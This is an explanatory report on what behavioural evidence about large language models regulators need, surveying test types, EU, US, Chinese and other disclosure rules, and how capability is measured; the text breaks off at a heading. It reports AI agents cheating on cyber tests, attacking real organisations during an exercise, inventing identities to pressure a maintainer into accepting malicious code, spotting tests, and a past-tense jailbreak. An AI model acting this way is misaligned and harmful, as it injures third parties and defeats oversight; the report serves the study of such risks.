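# What public behavioural evidence on large language models regulators need, and how it is gathered

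## What is behavioural evidence, and why do regulators depend on it?

Behavioural evidence about a large language model is a record of what the model does in tests or everyday use, not of how its developer built it. Examples include test scores, logs of what users asked, and security firms' accounts of attacks in which criminals used a model. Regulators (public bodies that can legally demand information from companies or impose duties on them) rely on this evidence because nobody can yet work out what a model will do by inspecting the model itself.

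A large language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, by predicting what should come next. Engineers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. They feed a network of simple processing units an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, whenever the network makes a mistake. A second stage of training turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

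A trained model has billions or trillions of weights, and what it has learned is spread across many of them at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, explains that researchers therefore often cannot trace how a particular input led to a particular output. Methods for looking inside a model rely on heavy simplifications and can mislead. Developers also cannot always predict what a new model will be able to do. In older safety-critical industries, a system often has to meet a numerical reliability threshold. Computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance about a language model, so someone has to run the model and observe what it does.

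### Model and system

The behaviour an observer sees depends on what surrounds the model. The model is only the trained network. People use a system, which is the model plus the instructions, tools and filters that a company adds. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software.

Two products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, show how much a model's behaviour can depend on the safeguards around it. In September 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has filters that block risky requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those filters for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. The test results are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public document in which a developer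 describes a model and how it performed. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts on known flaws in the Firefox browser's code, though the test setup lacked some of the browser's usual defences. When a Fable 5.1 user asks for that kind of help, the filters block the request, and on most interfaces an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic therefore rates Fable 5.1 as nearly identical to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), also from Anthropic, describes the same arrangement for the November versions.

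Filters are only one of the things that change how a model behaves. On Anthropic's own chat site, safety instructions accompany every conversation, and they improved the way the model handled harmful requests. Tools change behaviour even more. With a web browser, a memory and the ability to run commands, a model becomes an agent, which can pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. The computing budget matters too. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, capped one set of tests at 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. In another set it allowed up to 100 million, and its staff think scores would probably have kept rising beyond that. They also found that a later version of Claude Mythos Preview, released under the same name, did better than the one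 they had tested before.

A regulator who reads that a model passed or failed a test needs to know which version the testers ran, with which filters and tools, and for how long.

### Five kinds of evidence

The records that regulators use fall into five kinds.

| Kind of evidence | What it records | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do when testers help it do its best | Developers, government institutes, some outside researchers |
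| Failure and propensity | What a model gets wrong, and what it tends to do when it has a choice | Developers, government institutes, some outside researchers |
| Safeguard strength | How hard it is to get past trained refusals, filters and account checks | Developers and the testers they invite |
| Use and misuse | What people ask a deployed model, and what it answers | Almost always the developer alone |
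| Incidents | Events in which a model caused harm or nearly did | Victims, security firms, developers, testers |

People most often confuse capability with propensity. A capability test looks for the most a model can do. Testers try different prompts, add tools and allow many attempts, a process called elicitation. If the model still fails, that proves little, since another prompt might have succeeded. Propensity is how often a model behaves in a certain way, and testers report it as a rate under stated conditions. The technology news site The Decoder gives AISI's figures for cheating in cybersecurity tests, where each task had clear rules and a defined route to the solution. All five models tried to get around the rules in some runs, from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. A very capable model may rarely misbehave, while a less capable one may misbehave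 often, and a regulator would worry about the two cases for different reasons.

### Could this model help an unskilled person attack a hospital's network?

This is the sort of question a regulator has to answer, and each kind of evidence settles a different part of it.

Capability tests come closest to a direct answer. AISI built a simulated corporate network in which an attack takes 32 steps, and the newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. No human expert guided it, which suggests that the user's skill may matter less than it used to. But the simulated network had no active defences, and the test began after the attacker had got in. AISI says these results do not show how a model would perform against defended, real-world systems. A hospital's network might be better protected than the simulation, but at times not by much.

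An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to break into a test network, with permission, as professional security testers do. They paired participants of similar experience and let one member of each pair use a coding agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The assisted participants found more genuine weaknesses and reached more of the network, although someone working without help got the highest individual score. The same agent working alone never gained a foothold on any internal machine.

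That last result seems to conflict with AISI's, but the two teams tested different models, and Yu and colleagues' agent had to start from outside the network. Human help may still make a difference in gaining access. The study doesn't include the figure the regulator wants most, because the researchers matched people on their experience of security testing and did not set out to study beginners.

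Failure rates affect whom a model helps. An unreliable model plausibly helps experts more than novices, because a professional notices when a suggested command will not work and a beginner may not. Propensity raises a different worry, that an agent might attack a real organisation without being asked to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such a case from July 2026. In 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious sequence, an agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and it cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. Regulators therefore learn that the behaviour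 is possible, but not how often a hospital, for example, might face it.

Even a very capable model is of little use to an attacker who cannot get past its safeguards. In Fable 5.1, a detector reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything that looks cyber-related to a second model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic judges that getting past these filters is extremely difficult, though not impossible. Tests of such safeguards cover only the attacks that testers thought of, and only one company's product. Attackers can try other products, and so can researchers. Yu and colleagues say they chose their setup partly because it supported authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions.

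A developer can search its usage logs for signs that people are probing hospital systems, which no laboratory test can reveal. Intent is hard to judge from the logs, because a hospital's own security staff might ask exactly what an intruder would. The logs also end with the conversation, so the developer may never learn whether an attack went ahead. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it where no developer is monitoring them.

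Incidents are the only evidence that harm has already happened, but their causes are usually hard to separate. In November 2026 the security firm Bitdefender described an attack on schools with ransomware, which locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. *3AM Hits European Schools* (Baciu) calls it a hybrid operation, part human and part AI agent, and the first of its kind that the firm had investigated. *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack* (Ofonagoro, 2026) more cautiously describes an attack with signs of possible AI use. A regulator can fairly infer that a hospital could be attacked too. But the attackers were affiliates of a ransomware operation, hardly the unskilled person in the question, and investigators cannot rerun the attack without the model to see whether it would have failed.

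No one has yet run an experiment in which real beginners use the product as the public gets it, filters included, against a defended network. Until someone does, a regulator has to piece together an answer from evidence that different people produced for different purposes.

### Who holds the evidence

Developers know what data went into training, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and much of this never leaves the company. They also keep models in-house that are more capable than anything they sell. Outsiders cannot rebuild a leading model to check, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Even when a developer publishes a lot, it has usually run the tests itself. Anthropic, for example, ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house.

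This leaves regulators relying on the companies they regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the bargain behind California's frontier AI law. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to manage the risks and disclose their evidence, and the law gives government bodies the power to verify their claims.

### The evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma

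A model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the world. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap, and a regulator with full access to a developer's test results would still face it.

Tests can overstate a model's abilities, for instance when its training data included the test questions, and they can also miss dangers. In one experiment cited in the Report, models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests stayed about the same. Other researchers got harmful requests past a model's safety training just by putting them in the past tense. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used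 to be.

The other difficulty is that better evidence takes time. Bengio and colleagues describe an evidence dilemma in which policymakers who act early on thin evidence may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm. People disagree about how to choose between these risks, and rapid progress in AI makes the dilemma harder. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report* came out, AISI had revised the figure to 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on beat that trend as well. A regulator who waits a year for a careful study may find that few people still use the models it covers.

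### Three audiences

Who sees the evidence also matters. A regulator can receive it in confidence, including trade secrets and details of unrepaired weaknesses that no developer would want to publish. Developers give vetted outside evaluators special access. AISI, for example, could switch off the cyber filters on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it notes that the configurations it tested are not commercially available. The public has system cards, whatever testers choose to release, and its own experience of the filtered product.

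*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for public disclosure, beyond confidential disclosure to regulators. It finds systemic opacity in the industry and argues that public transparency improves accountability and competition, and helps consumers and future policymakers make better decisions.

When results are public, other teams can try to reproduce them or compare them with their own. AISI could compare its doubling time of 4.7 months with a similar figure of 4.2 months, based on software tasks from METR, a research non-profit. Publication also lets people compare developers. Anthropic generally takes its figures for rival models from their developers' publications or public leaderboards, and it warns that its own scores on one cyber test, measured with safeguards off, may not be directly comparable with leaderboard entries.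 Readers can only spot such a mismatch if the test conditions are published with the scores.

Hospitals and courts also need this evidence for decisions that regulators don't make. A hospital choosing an AI product wants to know how often the product fails and under what conditions. Legal liability for many AI harms is still unclear, and a court deciding who should pay after an attack would want to know what the developer's tests had shown before release.

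Publication also lets outsiders check the public body's own work. Although AISI is a testing institute without a regulator's powers, its July incident shows why this matters. Its staff had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and, by their own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Outsiders can assess that mistake because AISI published it, and the institute plans to have METR carry out an independent review.

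## What evidence do laws and international bodies ask for?

Most AI laws now in force require developers to document their own testing. The EU's law also lets officials test a model themselves. California, New York and Illinois have laws requiring safety frameworks and transparency reports, while the US federal government relies on developers to volunteer access. Chinese regulators use a standard that sets how many test questions a model must handle acceptably. None of the other instruments described below has such a pass mark.

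### What every developer must document in the EU

The AI Act applies directly in every EU country. Its duties for developers of general-purpose AI models (those that can competently perform many different tasks) took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce those duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's answers to common questions.

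EU lawmakers have postponed a different part of the Act, on high-risk uses of AI in areas such as employment and law enforcement, to 2 December 2027 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

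*Article 53* of the EU's amended AI Act requires every developer to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested a model and what its evaluations found. The developer has to share this documentation only if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it. The developer must also tell companies that build products on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used for training. The public is entitled to see only this summary, which doesn't describe how the model behaves.

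*Annex XI* of the Act, which the non-profit Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, lists the minimum contents of the file. For an ordinary general-purpose model, nearly every item concerns how the developer built it, including the number of weights, design choices, data sources, computing power and energy use. Article 53 mentions evaluation results, but the annex does not specify any for these models. A developer could complete the list without recording how often its model gives dangerous medical advice.

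Developers who release a model's weights and design under a free and open-source licence don't have to keep the file, unless the model is among the most advanced. So the AI Office has no behavioural evidence on many open-weight models by default, although it can download them and run its own tests like anyone else.

### Extra duties for the most advanced models

The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", which are so capable, and so widely used or potentially harmful, that their failures could spread through many products and damage public health, security or society as a whole. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

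*Article 55*, also reproduced from the Act by the Future of Life Institute, sets out the additional duties. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. The technical file must also describe the evaluation strategies and their results, the criteria and metrics, how the developer looked for limitations and, where applicable, the arrangements for red-teaming.

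Neither the article nor the annex specifies a test or sets a score. Lawmakers had little choice, because a test written into the Act in 2024 would be far too easy by now. But this means two developers can both comply while measuring different things.

The number of companies that the EU's systemic-risk duties will cover is uncertain. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance assumed that only about 5 to 15 developers would fall under them. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the computing threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to update the threshold. Otherwise, the AI Office could receive long reports on models that are nowhere near the frontier.

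### The Model Report

Article 55 is short, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains in detail how developers can comply with it. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive proof of compliance, but developers who do not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting their duties. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

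Signatories first write a framework that sets out risk tiers. Each tier is a measurable level, defined mainly by what a model can do, and the developer states in advance what protections a model would need on reaching it. The developer chooses the tiers but must justify them. Before releasing a model, the developer identifies the risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. It then reports this to the AI Office in a Model Report.

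If a developer ran a test like AISI's simulated network attack and it was relevant to a systemic risk, the Model Report would have to give the result, the tasks, the scoring method and how the testers drew out the model's abilities. It would also compare the score with any existing human baseline and with scores for other model versions and test settings.

The developer must add at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for many more. An official can often tell from a transcript, but not from a score alone, whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because a tool in the test setup broke. Random selection stops the developer from sending only its best examples. But if a model did something alarming in 2% of runs, five random samples would miss it about nine times in ten.

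To cover rare events, the Code also requires the developer to include any runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk. This depends on the developer noticing those runs and agreeing that they matter.

Other parts of the Model Report concern behaviour more broadly:

- The developer describes the model's capabilities and propensities, how people have used it and how they are expected to use it.
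- It states how it intends the model to behave, including the topics on which the model should refuse and the standing instructions that accompany every conversation.
- It compares the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have fully drawn out the model's abilities, which tells the AI Office how much of the safety case rests on the safeguards.
- It supplies any available reports from outside evaluators, or explains why it used none.
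- It describes how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The developer must also argue that the remaining risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that argument would fail. Stating these conditions may be the most useful requirement for a regulator. For example, a developer might argue that its model is safe because it cannot complete a certain kind of attack unaided. If a later test showed that it could, the developer would have to revise the report.

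The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later, but the developer must immediately give its reasons for proceeding. Officials may therefore not see the test results until release day or some weeks later, and the developer does not need their approval to release the model.

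After release, a developer updates the report when it has reason to think its safety argument no longer holds. Such reasons include a new tool, a larger computing budget, a serious incident or a better test method. If the developer deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed version. It also sends an update on its most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model is due within a month.

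Signatories to the European Commission's Code must keep monitoring a model once people are using it. The Code lists many methods, including user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, searches of public forums and known malware, and log analysis that protects privacy. Signatories must consider these methods but needn't adopt any particular one. They must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards.

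The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive material.

### What the AI Office can demand

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer for the documentation that the Act requires and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request by showing that it needs the information for its own work. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

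The AI Office can also test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this when the documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can hire independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or other means, including source code.

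The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for more than an ordinary interface, because the developer's filters might block the behaviour they want to examine. Officials can ask for the model's weights, access to the computers that host it, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state while it runs. They may have every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The developer must make sure that technical limits do not materially impede the evaluation.

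The Commission can require the developer to switch off logging of the Commission's tests. If the tests were logged, the developer could use the questions to work out what officials were looking for or to train a later model.

The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for developers with turnover above €500 million. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that refusing an information request can by itself lead to a fine.

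The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the initial evidence points to a breach of the Act. None of the US state laws described below gives officials comparable access to a model.

The AI Office needs enough staff to use these powers, since even employee-level access is of little use if nobody there has time to design the tests. Lawfare cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The experts who led the drafting of the Code had similar worries and wanted the AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

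The AI Office also has sources other than developers. Companies that build on a model can report suspected breaches by its developer through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). These companies may see failures in real use that never came up in the developer's tests. The AI Office has opened a tool for whistleblowers too.

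### The first requests, and the trouble with models still in testing

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes them in an analysis for a professional body for privacy specialists (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The document was titled "Simple request for information". Developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

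The European Commission asked AI developers how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained these questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Separately, more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

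*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients are in the US, Europe and Asia, but the Commission has not named them. Virkkunen said that some developers received no safety questions because officials had already been in close contact with them, so a company's absence from the list would not mean that the Commission had no concerns about it.

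According to these accounts, the safety questions were about procedures, such as whether a developer monitors use, and did not cover what the monitoring had found. This is a reasonable start, since officials need to know which records exist before they can ask for them. A Commission spokesman confirmed the requests on 1 September, and The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes them as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. According to Euractiv, a company that ignores a request can expect another one, and a fine if it ignores that too.

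The Commission took a firmer tone over the following weeks. On 11 September the same spokesman said that developers should get their advanced models under control and that recalls were possible in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, so a developer could argue that an unreleased model was not yet subject to Article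 55 when it broke into someone's network.

There are good arguments against the narrow reading. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, which would make little sense if the duties began only at release. Signatories of the Code have also agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. And the exception would not apply to a developer whose model was already on sale when the incident happened. Still, if the narrow reading prevailed, the Act would be weakest before release, when some of the most worrying recent behaviour has occurred.

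### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on developers publishing information. It covers developers who have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must follow it.

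When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Every covered developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This last requirement is unusual because it can give the state evidence about models the public has never used.

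SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test, so the developer decides how to assess a risk. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the developer breaks its own framework or makes false statements about catastrophic risk. This gives companies some reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is harder to show that a developer broke a vague promise than a precise one. But publication encourages precision, since critics can compare one framework with another.

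The law also defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come about through routes such as help with biological weapons or a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight. The definition would not cover a chatbot that gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice.

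New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's law, and like that law it requires large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports. It also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also requires frameworks and transparency reports.

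A developer can probably reuse much of the same material in all three states. But a summary seldom gives a regulator enough information to check a result. The state laws have no equivalent of the Model Report's random samples.

### The US federal government

Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, is the main federal instrument on testing frontier models. Under it, developers may give the government access to their models for up to 30 days, but they do not have to. It also provides for a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that outsiders cannot see. Government testers may learn a great deal this way. Thirty days is long enough to run many automated tests, but probably too short to recruit people for a careful uplift study, run it and analyse the results.

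By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to the publication Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

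### China's pass marks

In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. The current technical standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It grew out of TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024 that set the numbers below.

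The company prepares a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. Many of the risks are political, such as content that undermines state power or "core socialist values". Others include discrimination, breaches of privacy and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Assessors draw at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable.

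Two further tests concern refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of 300 or more questions from the first set. It may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample from the second set. The second limit stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything.

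These rules produce failure rates, which the EU and US laws do not require in any fixed form, but a rate is only as informative as the questions used. The company can write the question bank and carry out the assessment itself, so a model could do well on familiar wording and badly on a disguised version of the same request. An overall rate can also hide a weakness in one area. For some of the 31 risks, the minimum is 20 questions in a bank of 2,000, so a model that failed every question on one of these risks would lose only about one percentage point.

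The standard mostly measures whether a model produces forbidden or harmful content when asked. It was not designed to find out whether the model can carry out a long cyberattack, so a Chinese regulator with a full set of passing scores would know little about the capabilities that most concern the drafters of the EU Code.

### South Korea and the G7

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law depends more on cooperation than on deterrence, because the maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000) and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

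The international scheme is even less demanding. In 2023 the G7, a group of large advanced economies, agreed the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework for it in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire covering topics such as how they identify risks, test their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers.

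The common questions make it easier to compare companies from different countries. But the companies write the answers themselves, and the answers describe practices. A developer can truthfully say that it red-teams every model without revealing what the red team found.

### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who must comply | Evidence required | Recipient | Timing | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
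| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models, with an open-source exception | Technical file on training, testing and evaluation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Since August 2025; older models by August 2027 | Summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | Developers of systemic-risk models; the Code itself is voluntary | Evaluations, adversarial tests, incident reports; a Model Report under the Code | AI Office | Model Report by release, then updates | Summaries where necessary for managing systemic risk |
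| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on the largest | Framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk, incident reports | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026; report at release | Framework and transparency report |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Framework, transparency report, incident reports | The public and a new state office | In force from January 2027 | Framework and transparency report |
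| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Framework and transparency report | Chiefly the public | Report tied to a model's release | Framework and transparency report |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Nobody; developers volunteer | Access to the model for testing | Federal government | Up to 30 days | The benchmark is classified |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Public generative AI services that must register | Security assessment with test questions and pass rates | Cyberspace Administration | Before launch | List of registered services |
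| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Results of risk assessment and mitigation | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force since January 2026 | No general duty to publish the results |
| OECD reporting framework | Nobody; companies volunteer | Answers to a questionnaire | OECD | Periodic | The answers |

### Which kinds of evidence the rules reach

The rules cover capability better than any other kind of evidence, at least for the most advanced models. The EU Code is the most detailed, asking developers to define risk tiers by capability and explain how they brought out a model's full abilities. The US state laws lead to similar tests indirectly, because a developer can hardly assess the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack without testing whether its model could carry one out.

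The EU, California and New York also require developers to report serious incidents, though their definitions and deadlines differ. These reporting duties only work if someone notices the incident and connects it to a model.

Coverage of safeguards is less consistent. A Model Report must describe them and their limitations, and the Chinese standard measures refusals directly. The state laws require a developer to explain its protections, but no law in the table sets a minimum time that a filter must withstand a determined attacker.

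The evidence requested about failures and propensities depends largely on how bad the outcome could be. The EU Code covers a tendency to deceive or to evade oversight when it bears on a systemic risk. Everyday errors get far less attention outside China, even though they are the failures a hospital or school is most likely to encounter. For example, a Californian transparency report might never mention that a model invents a drug dose once in every thousand answers.

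The rules require few records of use and misuse. Signatories of the EU Code describe how people have used a model and monitor it after release, but they choose the methods and have no routine duty to hand over the underlying records. The Commission's first requests asked how developers do this monitoring. If the AI Office wanted to know how many people had sought a chatbot's help in attacking a hospital, it would probably have to request the figure under Article 91 and show that it needed the answer to judge whether the developer was complying with the Act.

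## How is it measured what a model can do?

Laws in the EU and the US states let developers choose their own capability tests, so a regulator who receives a score needs to know how the testers arrived at it. Testers choose a threat, turn it into tasks, get the model to perform them as well as it can, and score the results. They then estimate the score's uncertainty and compare the score with a threshold. A poor choice at any of these steps can make a dangerous model look harmless.

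### From a threat to a set of tasks

Suppose the worry is again an attack on a hospital's network. An intruder has to find a weakness, exploit it, move from one machine to the next and avoid notice. Testers write down this sequence, which they call a risk model, and look for the steps where a language model could help. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports that performance varied greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another. That is a reason to test all of these steps, since a low score in one area doesn't rule out help in the rest. The prompts should also suit the person in the scenario. For a beginner, testers can take them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems.

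Some threats are too dangerous to test directly. Testers can't have a model design a pathogen and then grow it to see whether it works, so they use a proxy, a harmless task that needs similar skills. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes several proxies that OpenAI used for GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model since November. In one, the model worked in a simulated laboratory and had to modify the DNA of three benign organisms. In another, called Bio-Probe, it estimated how likely an experiment was to support a hypothesis. OpenAI took the answers from 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model could not have read them during training.

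A proxy measure is informative only to the extent that it tracks the threat. A model that predicts the results of experiments well has useful scientific judgement, but building a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill.

### Drawing out the model's best performance

Elicitation, the process of drawing out a model's abilities, can change a score more than people expect. Testers rewrite prompts, add tools, and adjust settings such as temperature, which controls how much the answers vary. They may also train the model further on similar tasks. They also build scaffolding, software that connects the model to the tools and lets it try again after an error.

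Safeguards complicate these measurements, because a refusal is not evidence that a model lacks the ability. Testers either trick the model into answering or ask the developer for a version that doesn't refuse. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio received several versions of the same model, including one with no biological safeguards.

Testers should try as hard to draw out a model's abilities as the attacker they are concerned about would. A lone criminal might type a few prompts, while a state could spend months building software around a model. The AI Security Institute said in its early account that it was far from being able to claim it had got as much out of a model as a motivated attacker could. Testers therefore need to report how hard they tried along with the score.

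Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers refine their prompts on the same tasks they use for scoring, they may find prompts that work only on those tasks, so they use one set of tasks for refining prompts and another for scoring. Uneven effort also distorts comparisons between models. If a team spends three weeks on a new model and two days on the old one, some of the apparent progress comes from the team's extra work.

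### Scoring the answers

Cyber tasks are the easiest to score. Testers hide a piece of text, called a flag, inside a target computer, and the model succeeds if it finds the flag. Open-ended questions are harder to score. Experts write a list of what a good answer must contain, and a second language model grades the answers against the list. Testers then compare a sample of the second model's grades with those of human experts.

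The scoring rule can matter as much as the task. Two of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) ask a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks:

- ExploitGym has 869 challenges. The model earns credit only if it runs its own code on the target and a second AI agent confirms that it used the intended flaw. Getting halfway earns nothing.
- ExploitBench covers 41 flaws and gives partial credit for reaching up to 16 stages. It pools five attempts, so one complete success in five earns full marks for that flaw.

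GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but a model could get that score while failing four out of five attempts on every flaw. OpenAI warns that the model's knowledge of old flaws may have inflated the result, and it built another version of the benchmark from flaws that became known after the model's training data ended.

Errors in grading or setup can also make scores wrong. On a third test, SEC-bench Pro, OpenAI found that the public grading program could not reliably identify which flaw an attack had used, so it had another agent check the work. Nineteen days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because it had set up the original run wrongly.

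### How much could the score vary?

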